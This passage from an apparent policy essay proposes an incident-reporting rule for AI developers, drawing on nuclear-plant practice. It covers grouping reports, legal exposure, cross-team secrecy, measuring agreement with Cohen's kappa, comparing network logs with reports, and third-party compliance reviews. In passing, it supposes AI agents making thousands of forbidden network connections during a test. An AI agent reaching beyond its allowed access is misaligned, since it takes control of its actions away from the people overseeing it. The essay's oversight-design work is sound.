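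The rule could still miss a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which an engineer might have seen only ordinary traffic in the log. Detecting it would then require better monitoring or a report from the victim.

### Too many reports, and too many records

The most obvious objection is that this rule would produce too many reports. Many of a nuclear plant's 10,000 entries would not qualify under this rule, because something like a cracked sidewalk is neither on the list nor likely to cause serious harm. But one badly configured test of AI agents could make 5,000 forbidden connections overnight. The company should count these as one report because they have one cause.

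Software could group similar reports and put the most urgent first, as it does at some nuclear plants. A person should still decide which reports to close. If a developer used its own model to dismiss reports about that model's behaviour, it would be relying on the system under suspicion.

Lawyers may object that each report creates evidence of what the company knew and when. This is a real drawback, especially if the intake team closes a report that later proves correct. But the network log exists whether or not the engineer writes a report, and a plaintiff may find it. A dated record that someone traced the server and found it harmless could also help the company in court.

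Training staff to write down what they saw and leave out guesses about who is to blame is a better precaution than routing reports through the company's lawyers. Using lawyers could keep some of the discussion confidential, but in the United States this generally protects legal advice, not the underlying facts. It could also slow the intake team and encourage it to think about liability before danger.

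### Informal discussion and secrecy

A duty to report could make researchers more careful about what they say to each other, because an idle remark over lunch might count as evidence that the speaker believes there is a danger. The rule reduces this risk by giving the engineer a day to discuss an unlisted concern with colleagues before she has to decide whether to report it. It should also count a question to the intake team as a report.

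For listed events, discussion can't replace a report, but the report should take only a few minutes.

Secrecy between teams is harder to handle. AI developers often restrict information about unreleased models, so someone outside the project may not be allowed to see the log. For each restricted project, the company could give access to a few members of the intake team who don't work on it or answer to its managers. The engineer could also put the basic facts in the main report and the secret details in a separate file.

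Wider access creates some security risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. It suggests precautions for outside reviewers that would also suit an intake team, such as recording which files each person opens and limiting access by role.

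### How a company could test the rule

Before introducing the rule, the company could give staff 100 sample cases and ask which they would report. Suppose two engineers would each report 30 and they give the same answer in 80 of the 100 cases. That sounds good, but two people who each picked 30 cases at random would agree about 58% of the time, because 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

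κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The company should calculate kappa separately for listed events and unlisted concerns. A kappa of 0.52 for listed events would mean that an entry is badly worded or that staff don't know the list. For unlisted concerns, the same score might be a decent start, and the company could see whether worked examples raise it. The intake team should take the same test, since nuclear reviewers also disagree with each other.

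Staff can agree and still be wrong, as two engineers would if they both ignored every case. Some of the sample cases should therefore come from past incidents whose outcome is known, mixed with harmless cases that look similar.

Once the rule is in force, the company can compare its logs with the reports. If network records show 50 forbidden connections that staff had looked at, and staff reported 35 of them, the reporting rate is 70%. The NRC's auditors made a similar rough comparison when they read the control room logs of three reactors. They concluded that for every safety-related component failure a plant reported, several others fell below the reporting threshold.

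The company should publish these rates for whole teams and not use them to discipline individuals. Engineers may stop opening logs if they fear that doing so will expose them to blame.

Unlisted concerns leave no such record, so after each confirmed incident the company can check who saw early signs, whether they reported them and what happened to the report. This check will miss any problem that never becomes an incident.

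It should also track the time from seeing an event to reporting it, and from the report to a decision. Average closing times can be misleading because they leave out open reports. If 19 reports close within two days and one stays open for three years, as the one at Davis-Besse nearly did, the average will still be two days or less. The company should therefore show its Board the age of every open report.

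### What outside reviewers could check

A company that tests its own rule has an incentive to judge the results favourably. In a third-party compliance review, an independent organisation checks whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework. Anthropic and the Emirati technology company G42 had committed to such reviews by 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028.

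Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of review. The last row of the table applies them to the illustrative reporting rule.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the subject |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also operational and technical records |
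| What it could show about the reporting rule | Whether the rule exists on paper | Whether staff know and trust it | Whether the logs match the reports |

A minimalist review would repeat the mistake of the auditors at Davis-Besse, who trusted the paperwork. Under a reporting rule, reviewers should at least interview employees. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior managers. They also warn that some employees will censor themselves, so reviewers should speak to staff without their managers present.

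Reviewers could also randomly sample closed reports and check the reasons again. If they recheck 30 and find no mistakes, the true share of wrongly closed reports could still be almost 10%. If they recheck 100 and find none, it is probably below 3%. NRC inspectors similarly sample the problems that nuclear plants have identified themselves.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework itself is good enough. A developer could pass a compliance review by following a useless reporting rule, so reviewers should also see the results of the sample cases and the comparison of logs with reports.

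The reviews take money and staff time that a small developer may not have, and they matter only if the company acts on them. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could delay certain actions until it complies in key areas. For the reporting rule, a developer could postpone a launch if reviewers found that the intake team had closed a serious report about the model without checking the facts.
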